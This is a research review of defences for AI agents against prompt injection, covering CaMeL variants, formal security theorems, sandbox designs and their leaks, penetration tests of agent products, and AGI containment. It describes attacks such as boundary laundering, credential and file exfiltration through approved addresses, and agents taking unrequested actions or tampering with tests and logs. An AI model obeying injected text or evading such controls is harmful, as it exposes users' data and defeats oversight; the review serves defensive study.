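CaMeL assumes that the planner's instructions come from the user. In a group of agents, those instructions may come from another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October 2026 that this can defeat the design even if every agent in the group uses CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, one of which contains a hidden instruction. The coordinator's planner never sees the records, but its program pastes the summary into a message for a notification agent, which treats the entire message as its user's request. The notification agent's planner reads the hidden instruction and writes a program that also emails the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that was untrusted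 in one agent becomes trusted in the next.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each message sent between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planner can read, and values from tools, which stay hidden in variables and keep their tags. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. If the bill assistant worked with a bookkeeping agent, it could write "record the attached bill", but it couldn't copy the supplier's words into the instruction.

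Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that worked against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. However, the attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without a defence. They also ran the agents without policies on the data, so the zero success rate means that hostile text added no new actions in these tests, but it doesn't measure how often the text supplied a false value.

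Multi-CaMeL works for groups in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent. If agents share a memory or talk as equals, there may be no clear point at which to separate instructions from data.

### What these designs cost in finished work

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as performing comparably to an unprotected agent on AgentDojo's tasks. But CaMeL agents finished far fewer tasks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, probably in large part because an agent settling a dispute must act on what the evidence contains.

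Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Using it in each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. Stronger models seem better at writing programs that anticipate what might happen.

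Most of the failures occurred because the planner's plan was fixed before it received any data. If a tool's result showed that another step was necessary, the program had no way to add one. In other cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program that called it continued without detecting the substitution. The planner also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tools' descriptions.

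FIDES caused a larger drop in task completion in its 2025 tests with GPT-4o. Averaged over AgentDojo's four areas, an unprotected agent completed 84% of its tasks. The same agent completed 42% when policies blocked its unsafe actions, and FIDES completed 50%. In banking, completion fell from 98.8% to 52.5%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before acting, used the hidden variables more skilfully and raised completion of travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, and a current one would probably do better, but it still couldn't complete the tasks that FIDES blocks on purpose, such as paying a bill according to instructions in an untrusted file.

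Progent preserved nearly all of its agents' usefulness on AgentDojo but leaves an attacker the most room to alter the details of a permitted action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a June 2025 paper, concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. It recommends building agents that can do less. For example, a developer could split the bill-paying assistant into a fixed program that pays known suppliers and a more flexible agent that handles the rest of the mail and has no access to the bank.

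## What can be proved about a language-model agent under attack?

The tests of CaMeL, FIDES and Progent measured how often particular attacks succeeded. Researchers have also proved that some mistakes by language-model agents are unavoidable and that certain designs prevent certain leaks.

### Two situations that look the same

Suppose the bill-paying assistant receives an email giving a new bank account for the electricity company, and either the company or a fraudster could have sent that exact email. If the assistant can't check who owns the account, it can't be right in both situations.

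Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that many attacks have this form. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the appropriateness of passing on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what authority it is shared. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these that would justify the action if it were true. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores all such claims will also refuse refunds that the department head really did approve.

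The paper's appendix turns this into a theorem. After making whatever checks it can, the agent has an observation *o*, which includes its verified evidence, the claims it couldn't verify, its memory and its tool results. A policy gives the probability *p* that the agent takes an action after observing *o*. Now take two states of the world that both produce *o*. The action is right in one, while in the other an attacker has arranged the same appearance and the action is wrong. The policy depends only on *o*, so *p* is the same in both:

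chance of carrying out the attack + chance of blocking the legitimate action = p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of these chances is therefore 1/2 or more. If the policy never acts at random, one of them is 1.

An assistant that pays such bills 30% of the time will pay 30% of the fraudulent ones and leave 70% of the genuine ones unpaid. The theorem doesn't determine which mistake is worse. Suppose paying a fraudster costs the user $84 and refusing a genuine change costs $2 worth of time. If 1% of these emails are fraudulent, always paying costs an average of $0.84 per email and always refusing costs $1.98. If 5% are fraudulent, the averages are $4.20 and $1.90. Acting at random gives an average cost in between. Always refusing becomes the best policy once more than about 2.3% of the emails are fraudulent, and attackers can raise that share by sending more fraudulent emails.

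Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian stress that their theorem applies only where such a pair of situations exists, which depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. A phone call to the electricity company would let the agent tell the two situations apart, so the theorem would no longer apply to them. Signed messages, questions to the user and outside records can distinguish other pairs. The researchers argue that each kind of check covers only some of the stories an attacker can invent. They also predict, but have not proved, that claims an agent can't verify will become more common as agents work more independently.

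In experiments, agents made mistakes that a check might have prevented. An attacking model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for a read-only task such as a summary. With up to 45 attempts per scenario, the attacker got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for untuned emails. Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user. An assistant that could search the user's sent mail might have detected many of these forgeries. The assistant in the experiments had also been instructed not to ask the user before sending.

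More information also helped in a test without an attacker. When the models had a history of earlier requests, they carried out fewer requests that went beyond what the user had authorised. The rate fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys strangers

A guarantee is still possible if it doesn't depend on the agent recognising an attack. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves guarantees against data theft for agents that, like CaMeL's, fix a plan before reading anything from outsiders. A trusted monitor allows or denies every tool call and every attempt to read outside text.

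A leak is hard to define. Computer scientists often require noninterference, which means that nothing an attacker observes depends on the user's secrets. Useful assistants break this rule by design. For example, if Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, what a stranger receives depends on her calendar.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan, monitor and stored data, but whose model never obeys text from outsiders. The real agent is relatively secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent could not also leak. More exactly, suppose an attacker sends the same text to two copies of the real agent that hold different secrets, and observes a difference between them. Then some text, not necessarily the same one, must also reveal a difference between two copies of the reference agent holding those secrets.

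Suppose a stranger's email tells Alice's agent to send her calendar, and the agent obeys. This does not count as a leak, because the stranger could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting. If the email also makes the agent send a password reset code, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send it.

This definition can miss large differences in how much an attacker learns. Suppose a plan lets a stranger guess a four-digit PIN once and learn whether the guess was right, but an injection makes the real agent send the whole PIN. The real agent still counts as secure because, for any two PINs, a stranger who guessed one of them could also tell apart two reference agents holding those PINs. Dongol gives a stricter definition that this agent fails. The paper's main theorem also holds under the stricter definition.

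### Revoking tools when untrusted text arrives

The theorem concerns a rule that Dongol calls a fence. When the agent first reads something from an outsider, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could trigger.

In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the account number, which would reveal the number to whoever runs the site. With a fence, the monitor revokes the web tool when the email arrives and then denies the call to open the address.

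The proof matches the real agent with the reference agent step by step. Whenever the real agent makes an injected call, the monitor silently denies it and the reference agent waits. Every other step is the same for both, so the attacker receives the same messages in the same order.

The agent has to give up the web tool before it reads the email. If it waits until after it has looked up the account number, the email can first trigger a web call that leaks the number. Giving up the tool just before the lookup protects the account number, but not private data already in the agent's memory.

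The theorem holds for every plan and a very wide range of model behaviour. The attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and when the model follows them, and an injected call can contain anything in the agent's memory. A defence that works by trying to influence how the model responds to text therefore adds nothing to the guarantee. For example, Dongol proves that marking untrusted text doesn't stop the leak of Alice's account number, whatever marks the agent uses, because the attacker can choose a model that follows instructions in marked text.

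Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified the theorem and the verdicts on 25 small example agents. The proofs and definitions total about 31,600 lines, and Claude Code helped write them. Ten agents were secure, though most of those verdicts cover only one attack. Nine leaked, and the result for the other six depended on what the attacker could see or on another condition.

The theorem's assumptions exclude many agents and attacks:

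| What the fence theorem assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| A plan fixed before the agent reads outside text | Agents whose model chooses every step as it goes |
| One tool call per injected instruction | Injected programs that change a stored value which the plan later sends |
| A model that obeys on a schedule fixed in advance | A model that decides when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses |
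| Calls that return only whether the monitor allowed them | A search engine run by the attacker, which can choose its reply after seeing the query |
| An attacker who sees the contents and order of messages | Information revealed by timing, visible refusals or the number of messages |
| A monitor that controls all access to tools and outside text | An unmonitored browser, or memory that carries hostile text between sessions |

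The first exclusion alone rules out the ordinary agent loop. The definition also covers only leaks, so an email that makes the assistant pay the wrong account without revealing any private data is not a failure under relative security.

A fence can also prevent the agent from doing its task. An assistant that loses its payment tool when it opens an email can't pay the bill in that email. Relative security doesn't detect this loss, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the tool too. Dongol points out that a monitor that denied every call would satisfy relative security. In the terms of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem, the fence sets *p* to zero for the tools it revokes, which blocks legitimate uses of those tools as well as attacks.

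The user's approval can make a tool available again, but the protection depends on what that approval permits. Suppose Alice approves a reply and the monitor then allows the agent to send any one message. An injected instruction can make the agent send her private data first, and the monitor then blocks her reply. If the monitor allows only the exact reply Alice approved, an injected call can send nothing else. An attacker who can observe when messages are sent may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply, because an injected attempt to send matching data makes the reply go out one step early.

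### Checking that the task gets done

Relative security concerns only what must not happen. Nikolaou and colleagues also check that a plan will do what it should. CaMeLoT, their advance check of CaMeL programs, uses rules written in computation tree logic, which describes the paths through a program's map of possible states. AG means "on every path, at every step", and AF means "on every path, at some point". For the bill-paying assistant, two rules might be:

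AG(the assistant pays ⇒ the account comes from a trusted source)

AF(the assistant pays the bill or reports it to the user)

The AG rule here is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. The AF rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. A plan that does nothing satisfies the safety rule but breaks the liveness rule.

The map has a state for each relevant step of the program. It includes both outcomes of every branch and lets a loop stop or continue after each round. In one example, a plan reads some chat messages, asks the quarantined reader to find Bob's email address in them, and sends a message to that address. This breaks a rule that recipients must be trusted, because the address is tagged as untrusted. A tool called nuXmv searches the map and finds the path to this violation. The search can cover the whole map because the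 map is finite, though no method can settle such questions for every possible program.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles computer security alerts. One never isolated the infected computer, and another opened a ticket without resolving it or passing it on. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers designed the plans to break rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the result shows what kinds of rules CaMeLoT can check but not how often real plans break them.

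CaMeL and CaMeLoT were also compared on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies in advance. The other six depend on facts that appear only while the program runs, such as who can read a shared file. In 22 of the tasks, both systems allowed a plan that didn't do what the user had asked, so checking security rules alone isn't enough.

A language model adds rules about the task itself by reading the user's request and choosing from ten kinds of rule, such as "b only after a". Ordinary software then translates these choices into logic. The model identified exactly the right set of required actions for 85 of the 97 tasks, but for only 12 of the 16 banking tasks. The check also treats tools as black boxes, so it can establish that the plan calls the payment tool but not that the money arrives.

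### A correct proof of the wrong policy

These proofs don't depend on predicting what the model will do. Within the limits in the table, Dongol's theorem holds even if the model treats any text as an instruction. CaMeLoT's map includes both branches wherever the model's answer could decide between them. A more persuasive email can't break either result, because both proofs already cover the case where the email misleads the model.

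As with any enforced policy, the rules may be wrong. In the banking tasks where the model listed the wrong actions, nuXmv would still check a plan against the wrong rules. The rule about trusted accounts also gives no protection if the user has already copied a fraudster's account number into the list of payees.

For Dongol's agents, the plan acts as the policy, because any disclosure that the plan makes on its own passes the comparison. If Alice's plan sends her calendar to everyone who requests a meeting, the agent still counts as secure when it sends the calendar to a stalker who requests one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem also assumes a standard for which actions are appropriate.

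### Can a model of the world include an adversary?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending guarantees from an AI system's software to its effects on the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. The verifier may produce a proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. For the bill-paying assistant, the specification might limit the chance of paying a fraudster to one in a million per year.

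The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and be conservative where it can't be exact. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing is likely to be inadequate against adversaries, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time working out directly what might go wrong. The objection is more serious against an adversary, who can look for what the model leaves out. For instance, Dongol's theorem does not cover a search engine run by the attacker, so an attacker might try running one.

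In the post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a prediction that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct even if it doesn't give the exact temperature. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, includes everything that could happen and perhaps much that couldn't.

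Dongol's theorem similarly allows for every text a fraudster could write, rather than predicting which one they will write. This works because text can reach the agent only through known channels. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, argues in a comment on Ammann's post that proofs about a system's software are enough if an adversary can attack only through its digital channels, but that proofs against physical attacks also require a model of the device.

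Hatfield-Dodds replied that it was "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations could be feasible and still give meaningful guarantees. A sound model may have to allow for so many possibilities that it is no longer useful. If it allows for any email to be false, the verifier can approve only an assistant that never pays based on an unconfirmed email. Another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a system would need to guarantee that nobody could manipulate its user.

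Ammann accepts much of this limit. The approach works better for electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, than for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. That excludes much of a general agent's work, but the approach can still apply to the software that confines the agent. Ammann considers secure software one of the most important uses of these methods.

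The two also disagree about monitoring. Ammann proposes comparing a running system's observations with the world model's predictions, and switching to a simpler, safer controller if they differ. Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection seems too strict, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal that the model is wrong. But monitoring can't detect a fraudulent email that produces exactly the same observations as an honest one.

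Ammann also expected AI to make formal models and proofs much less work to produce. Claude Code helped produce Dongol's 31,600 lines, which supports this for proofs. Someone who understands how the agent will run still has to check the assumptions. Isabelle can confirm that a theorem follows from the assumption that attackers can't write to the agent's trusted sources, but whoever installs the agent has to realise that a calendar open to outside invitations isn't a trusted source.

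## What does a sandbox protect, and where does it leak?

Dongol's theorem assumes a monitor that controls every tool an agent can use and all the outside text it can read. In practice, much of that control comes from a sandbox. An attacker may exploit a bug in the sandbox, but many successful attacks have used access that the sandbox's rules allowed.

### From process restrictions to virtual machines

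A program needs the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, use the network or start another program. An attacker who takes over the kernel controls the whole machine. The main kinds of sandbox differ in how much of the host machine's kernel the agent's code can reach.

| Kind of sandbox | What confines the agent's code | What must have no exploitable bug | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
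| Process restrictions, such as Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux | The host's kernel blocks files and connections that the rules don't allow | The host's kernel and the rules | Very little delay |
| Container | The host's kernel gives the code its own view of files and running programs | The host's kernel and the software that starts the container | Preparing a copy of every file and tool the code needs |
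| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | An ordinary program intercepts requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself | That program and the parts of the host's kernel it still uses | Slower file access, and trouble with some programming tools |
| Virtual machine | The code runs on its own kernel and simulated hardware | The software that runs the virtual machine, and the parts of the host it relies on | A longer start, and more work to share files and connections |

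*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a sandbox that gives each job its own virtual machine. It points out that containers share a kernel, so a kernel bug affects all of them. An attacker who takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the software that runs the virtual machine.

Small virtual machines, such as those made by the program Firecracker, start in a few hundred milliseconds or less. That is quick for a long job but slow for an agent that runs many short commands. *Sandlock* (2026) gives the example of a Python command that takes 50 milliseconds, and proposes a sandbox based on process restrictions, designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. If an agent ran 200 commands, each in a new virtual machine that took 200 milliseconds to start, it would wait 40 seconds, compared with two seconds at 10 milliseconds each. Reusing one virtual machine avoids most of the wait,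 but anything hostile that one command leaves behind is still there for the next.

The delay a sandbox adds often matters little because calls to the language model take much longer. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection and made sequential file reads 20–40% slower, while each call to the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds. The slower file access would presumably matter more for an agent that repeatedly compiles a large program.

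The type of sandbox doesn't determine how secure a product is. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five products at their default settings on one Linux server. They first ran 28 checks for host information that sandboxed code should not see. The container product revealed ten details, including the server's disk serial numbers. gVisor revealed two, one of the three virtual machine products revealed one, and the other two revealed none. These leaks help an attacker identify the machine but don't let code escape the sandbox.

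Other results varied among products of the same type. A filter limited Firecracker to 55 kinds of request to the host's kernel, while another virtual machine product had no such filter. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually released a fix on the day a flaw became public, but one product's default version of Firecracker had not changed for 399 days. Another product relied on virtual machine software with no published vulnerabilities, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't count that as a sign of safety because they found no academic study of the software and no continuing automated search for its bugs.

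Their comparison assumes that one organisation runs untrusted code on its own servers. It leaves out attacks between customers who share a server, and it doesn't test for undiscovered bugs. A virtual machine may also be too weak for some agents. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a model skilled at hacking.

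### Files, passwords and connections

An agent sealed off completely would be safe but useless, so someone has to decide which files, accounts and websites it may use.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory rules for coding agents. The sandbox should block connections to unapproved sites, writing outside the workspace (the folder that holds the agent's current project), and changes by the agent to its own configuration files. The last rule applies even to configuration files in the workspace, because they can contain commands that the agent's software later runs outside the sandbox.

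The operating system has to enforce such rules. Software that checks each tool call can inspect the command an agent requests but can't control the other programs that the command starts. An operating-system rule against writing to a folder applies to any program that tries to write there. Many developers instead rely on lists of forbidden commands. Rashidi describes a study that collected 1,709 of these lists from public projects and found that 69.0–98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass.

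Passwords and access keys are safest outside the sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder. When the agent contacts an approved site, a proxy on the host (software that the agent's network traffic passes through) replaces the placeholder with the real key. The proxy does this only for exact addresses and in one part of the request, and it removes the key from any reply. A hostile email therefore can't make the agent reveal the key, but it can still make the agent use the account that the key opens.

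Egress control usually means blocking all outbound connections except to approved sites. NVIDIA also recommends restricting which servers the sandbox can use to look up internet addresses, because a lookup can carry stolen data.

For anything not on the lists, the software can ask the user. NVIDIA warns against saving the answer, because an attacker could later use a permission the user gave for a good reason. But asking every time tires users. NVIDIA's solution allows routine work without asking and forbids the most dangerous actions even if the user approves them, so the software only has to ask about a few unusual cases.

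### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different sandbox for each of three products, according to its May 2026 account.

The chat service claude.ai runs code in a short-lived gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. This sandbox mainly protects Anthropic's own systems and keeps its customers apart. The code can't damage the user's computer, but it can't work on the files there either.

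Claude Code runs on the user's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were programmers who could judge the commands. Within weeks, however, users developed approval fatigue and approved about 93% of the requests.

Anthropic then added process restrictions using Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Claude Code could now read files and write in its workspace without asking, while the sandbox blocked the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, but that doesn't show whether users examined the remaining requests more carefully. A process outside the sandbox determines whether to confine each command, and persuasive hostile text or a careless approval can cause a command to run unconfined.

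A later option, auto mode, has a model approve commands in place of the user. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

The third product, Claude Cowork, is a desktop agent for office work. Its users may not be able to judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic put it in a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user shares. The user can make a folder read-only or allow changes but no deletions. The bill-paying assistant, for instance, could get read-only access to a folder of last year's bills. The user's passwords stay on the host, and the virtual machine receives a limited access token for each session.

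In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and nothing outside could exempt it from the machine's restrictions. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork couldn't explain the problem. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls what the code can reach.

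Anthropic also moved local connectors, the programs that link Cowork to things like databases, onto the host because some of them could not work inside the virtual machine. They now have the same access as other software on the computer, so the virtual machine does not protect against a malicious one.

### Code that ran too early and a user who was deceived

A sandbox does not protect against code that runs before its rules apply. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. When a user opened a software project, Claude Code read the project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could include startup commands, so a stranger's project could run code on the user's computer before the user answered. Rashidi confirmed two flaws of this type in the US national vulnerability database. One of them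 could send the user's Anthropic access keys to an attacker.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by waiting to read the project's settings until the user has agreed to trust the folder. The bill-paying assistant would have a similar flaw if it opened email attachments to prepare previews before its restrictions took effect.

In an internal phishing exercise at Anthropic, Claude Code sent out login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The exercise shows the limits of asking the user for permission, because the request would have gone to the employee who had already been deceived. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same.

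Claude Code's sandbox allows reading by default, so the agent in this exercise could still have read the credentials unless someone had excluded that file. Without that exclusion, only the network block would have kept them on the machine. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace for this reason, but lists it as an additional measure rather than one of its three mandatory rules.

Anthropic nearly spread the attack further while investigating it. Staff shared the prompt on the company's internal Slack, and someone pointed out that some of its agents read Slack. Staff then added a marker to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

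### Why an approved address grants so much

Cowork, the desktop agent, uploaded files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Its sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's API, which software uses to access the Claude models, but the same address also accepts file uploads to any customer's account. The hidden instructions included a key to the attacker's account, and the proxy allowed the upload because it checked only that the destination was on the approved list.

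Anthropic had thought of the list as a set of places that Claude could safely contact, but now treats each entry as permission to use every function at that address. A connection to a mail server lets the bill-paying assistant reply to the electricity company, but also lets it send the user's bank statements to anyone. A company that approves a file-storage site for its own documents may also be approving every other customer's storage on that site.

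To fix the leak, Anthropic put another proxy inside the virtual machine. It passes only API requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. Anthropic could not do the same check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other customer.

That solution is harder to apply to other companies' services. Anthropic issues the tokens and knows what a legitimate request looks like, while a business that lets its agent use an outside site may do neither. *Sandlock* offers a more general control, with rules for the type of request and the part of a site it goes to. An agent could then be allowed to read a supplier's help pages but not to upload anything. Private data could still leak, because a request to read a page can include it in the page's address, as with Alice's account number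 in Dongol's example.

### What a perfect sandbox leaves exposed

Suppose the bill-paying assistant runs in a virtual machine with no bugs. It has no bank password, and it can connect only to the mail server and the payment gateway. A hostile email could still make it delete the user's messages, overpay the electricity company or forward old bills to a stranger. All these actions use permissions the assistant needs for its work, so the sandbox allows them.

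Anthropic accepts this limit for Cowork, where a compromised agent could still damage anything in the shared folder. An agent can also be dangerous without an attacker, and a sandbox would stop only those actions that crossed its boundary. Rashidi describes a study of 500 harmless tasks in which agents sometimes took actions nobody had requested. When the researchers removed a sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, the rate for Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

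Narrower permissions reduce the possible damage. An agent that can only read a database, for example, can't erase it. Some damage is also reversible. *Sandlock* can hold back an agent's file changes until the user previews them and decides whether to keep them. But no sandbox can take back an email once someone has read it, and a payment may be just as hard to recover.

Researchers also use "sandbox" for a test environment with imitation websites and accounts, and an agent's success there can look like evidence that it is safe with real ones. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, reviewed 169 sources and divided these environments into five overlapping types:

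- simulations, such as a virtual city for testing a self-driving car
- digital twins, which are models linked to a real machine or process
- security ranges, where researchers can safely carry out attacks
- regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises a limited trial
- agent environments, with tools and websites for an agent to use

Singh and colleagues assess the evidence from a test on 15 dimensions, such as whether others can repeat it and whether it contained possible harm. Each receives a grade of absent, weak, moderate or strong. They then limit the strength of any safety claim to that of its weakest necessary support:

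L(D) = min over d in Rel(D) of e(d)

A claim about an agent depends on several dimensions of evidence, each with its own grade. Suppose an agent completes nearly every task on a set of imitation websites. The records are complete and anyone can repeat the test, so the grades for those dimensions are strong. But the test included no prompt injection and provided no evidence that permission checks would protect a real account. Containment therefore has no grade, and another thousand successful tasks would not support a claim that the agent is safe with real accounts.

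The rule is a cautious convention, not an estimate of the probability of harm. Singh and colleagues assigned the grades themselves and ran no new experiments. Most of their review is about robots, vehicles and industrial systems. For agents, it is mainly useful for identifying which test is missing.

### What penetration testers found

In a penetration test, security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tests that IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed commercial agent products.

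The first product diagnosed and repaired bugs in software projects. Anyone who could post a bug report could include instructions that the agent read but the web page didn't display. The developers had restricted the agent to a list of approved commands, but some of these could start other programs, so the testers could run their own code. From inside the container, they could also connect to a server outside the company and access internal storage that held copies of other projects.

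The second product let customers build their own agents and was designed to run their code. Its container did not restrict outgoing connections either, and it held leftover security certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files carried over from one container to the next, so one customer might have been able to read another's data.

In both cases, much of the damage was possible because the developers had given the container access to the network and to sensitive data. A stronger kind of sandbox with the same permissions would have had many of the same problems. The company's monitoring also missed the attacks because the activity came from its own trusted services. The first product's developers had also relied on the user's approval, saying that a user who tagged a bug report for the agent was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", although that user could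 not see the hidden instructions.

Tests of two products by one team can't show how common these weaknesses are, and both tests are over a year old. The testers also had access to the first product's source code, though they say a determined attacker could have learned much the same without it. Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, later demonstrated vulnerabilities in three other products, the programming agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only changed what the model said and required entries to cross a security boundary during ordinary use.

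Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. OpenClaw had a container sandbox for tools, but its main session ran outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges. Pirch and colleagues similarly found that running OpenClaw-type agents securely takes careful configuration and detailed knowledge of the system.

### How many people use a sandbox

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI programming agents. Of these users, 26 (38.2%) were running their agents in a sandbox, seven had stopped, and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

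Prasakis recruited the respondents through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and a university course, and describes the survey as informal. About a third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be much less common among users in general. The survey may also undercount sandbox use among its respondents, because seven of the 35 people who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their agent was sufficient. If all seven had it switched on, the share of respondents using a sandbox would rise to 49%.

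Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 21 said they had never considered it, and nine said the added security didn't seem worth the effort. The 33 current and former users complained more about inconvenience than about speed. Eight had trouble with network connections, eight had to set up all their tools again, and seven found it hard to share files, while only four said their sandbox was slow.

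Prasakis designed SideKernel, a virtual machine sandbox for Macs, to remove some of that inconvenience. It automatically shares the user's current folder with the agent, which can then edit or destroy anything in it. A proxy on the host supplies the agent's Claude credentials, so the user doesn't have to log in again and the credentials stay outside the virtual machine. The user can also cut off the sandbox's internet access, except for the connection to Anthropic's API, which Claude needs. Files leaked from Cowork through a connection to the same API, so SideKernel can prevent such a leak only if its proxy blocks or replaces a key supplied by an attacker.

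## Could a container hold a far more capable agent and leave it useful?

Years before anyone sold coding agents, researchers asked whether a container could hold an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. Such an agent might find flaws the container's builders had missed, or talk someone into letting it out. The container would also have to be open enough for the agent to be useful.

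### The first designs

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) defined the confinement problem and proposed a protocol for questioning a confined AI. Yampolskiy hoped the protocol would delay harm from a superintelligent AI, but doubted that anyone could confine one for long.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, concentrated on testing. Developers will want to test an AGI before they trust it, but a capable enough AGI might tamper with the test. Slides for a talk, MIRI's *The AGI Containment Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list what a container has to provide:

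- It runs only the code its developers want, where they want it.
- It has no unexpected channels for input or output.
- Its logs and debugging information are accurate.
- It has reliable tripwires, which shut the AGI down if they detect something suspicious.
- Developers can repeat a run exactly.
- A reset removes everything the AGI left behind, even in the hardware.
- One test can't affect another.

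Most of these requirements protect the test rather than the outside world. Unplugging the network cable, for example, does not stop an AGI from falsifying its own logs.

In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the same three researchers surveyed the available tools. They considered physical disconnection, process restrictions, virtual machines, programming languages that prevent a program from introducing new code, and emulators that imitate a processor one instruction at a time, which is very slow. They recommended layering tools of different kinds, because similar tools tend to have similar weaknesses. An agent would then have to break an inner layer before it could probe the next, and alarms in the outer layers might catch it in between.

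They also sort containment by how much inconvenience developers will accept:

| Level | When developers might use it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | They don't think they have an AGI yet | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | They may be close to human-level AI and will accept moderate costs | Special hardware, emulation, live outside supervision |
| Heavy | They assume the AI can exploit any flaw that exists in theory | A few yes/no answers, computing on encrypted data, a very remote data centre |

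Nearly all the sandboxes that people now use for coding agents and assistants are light by this standard.

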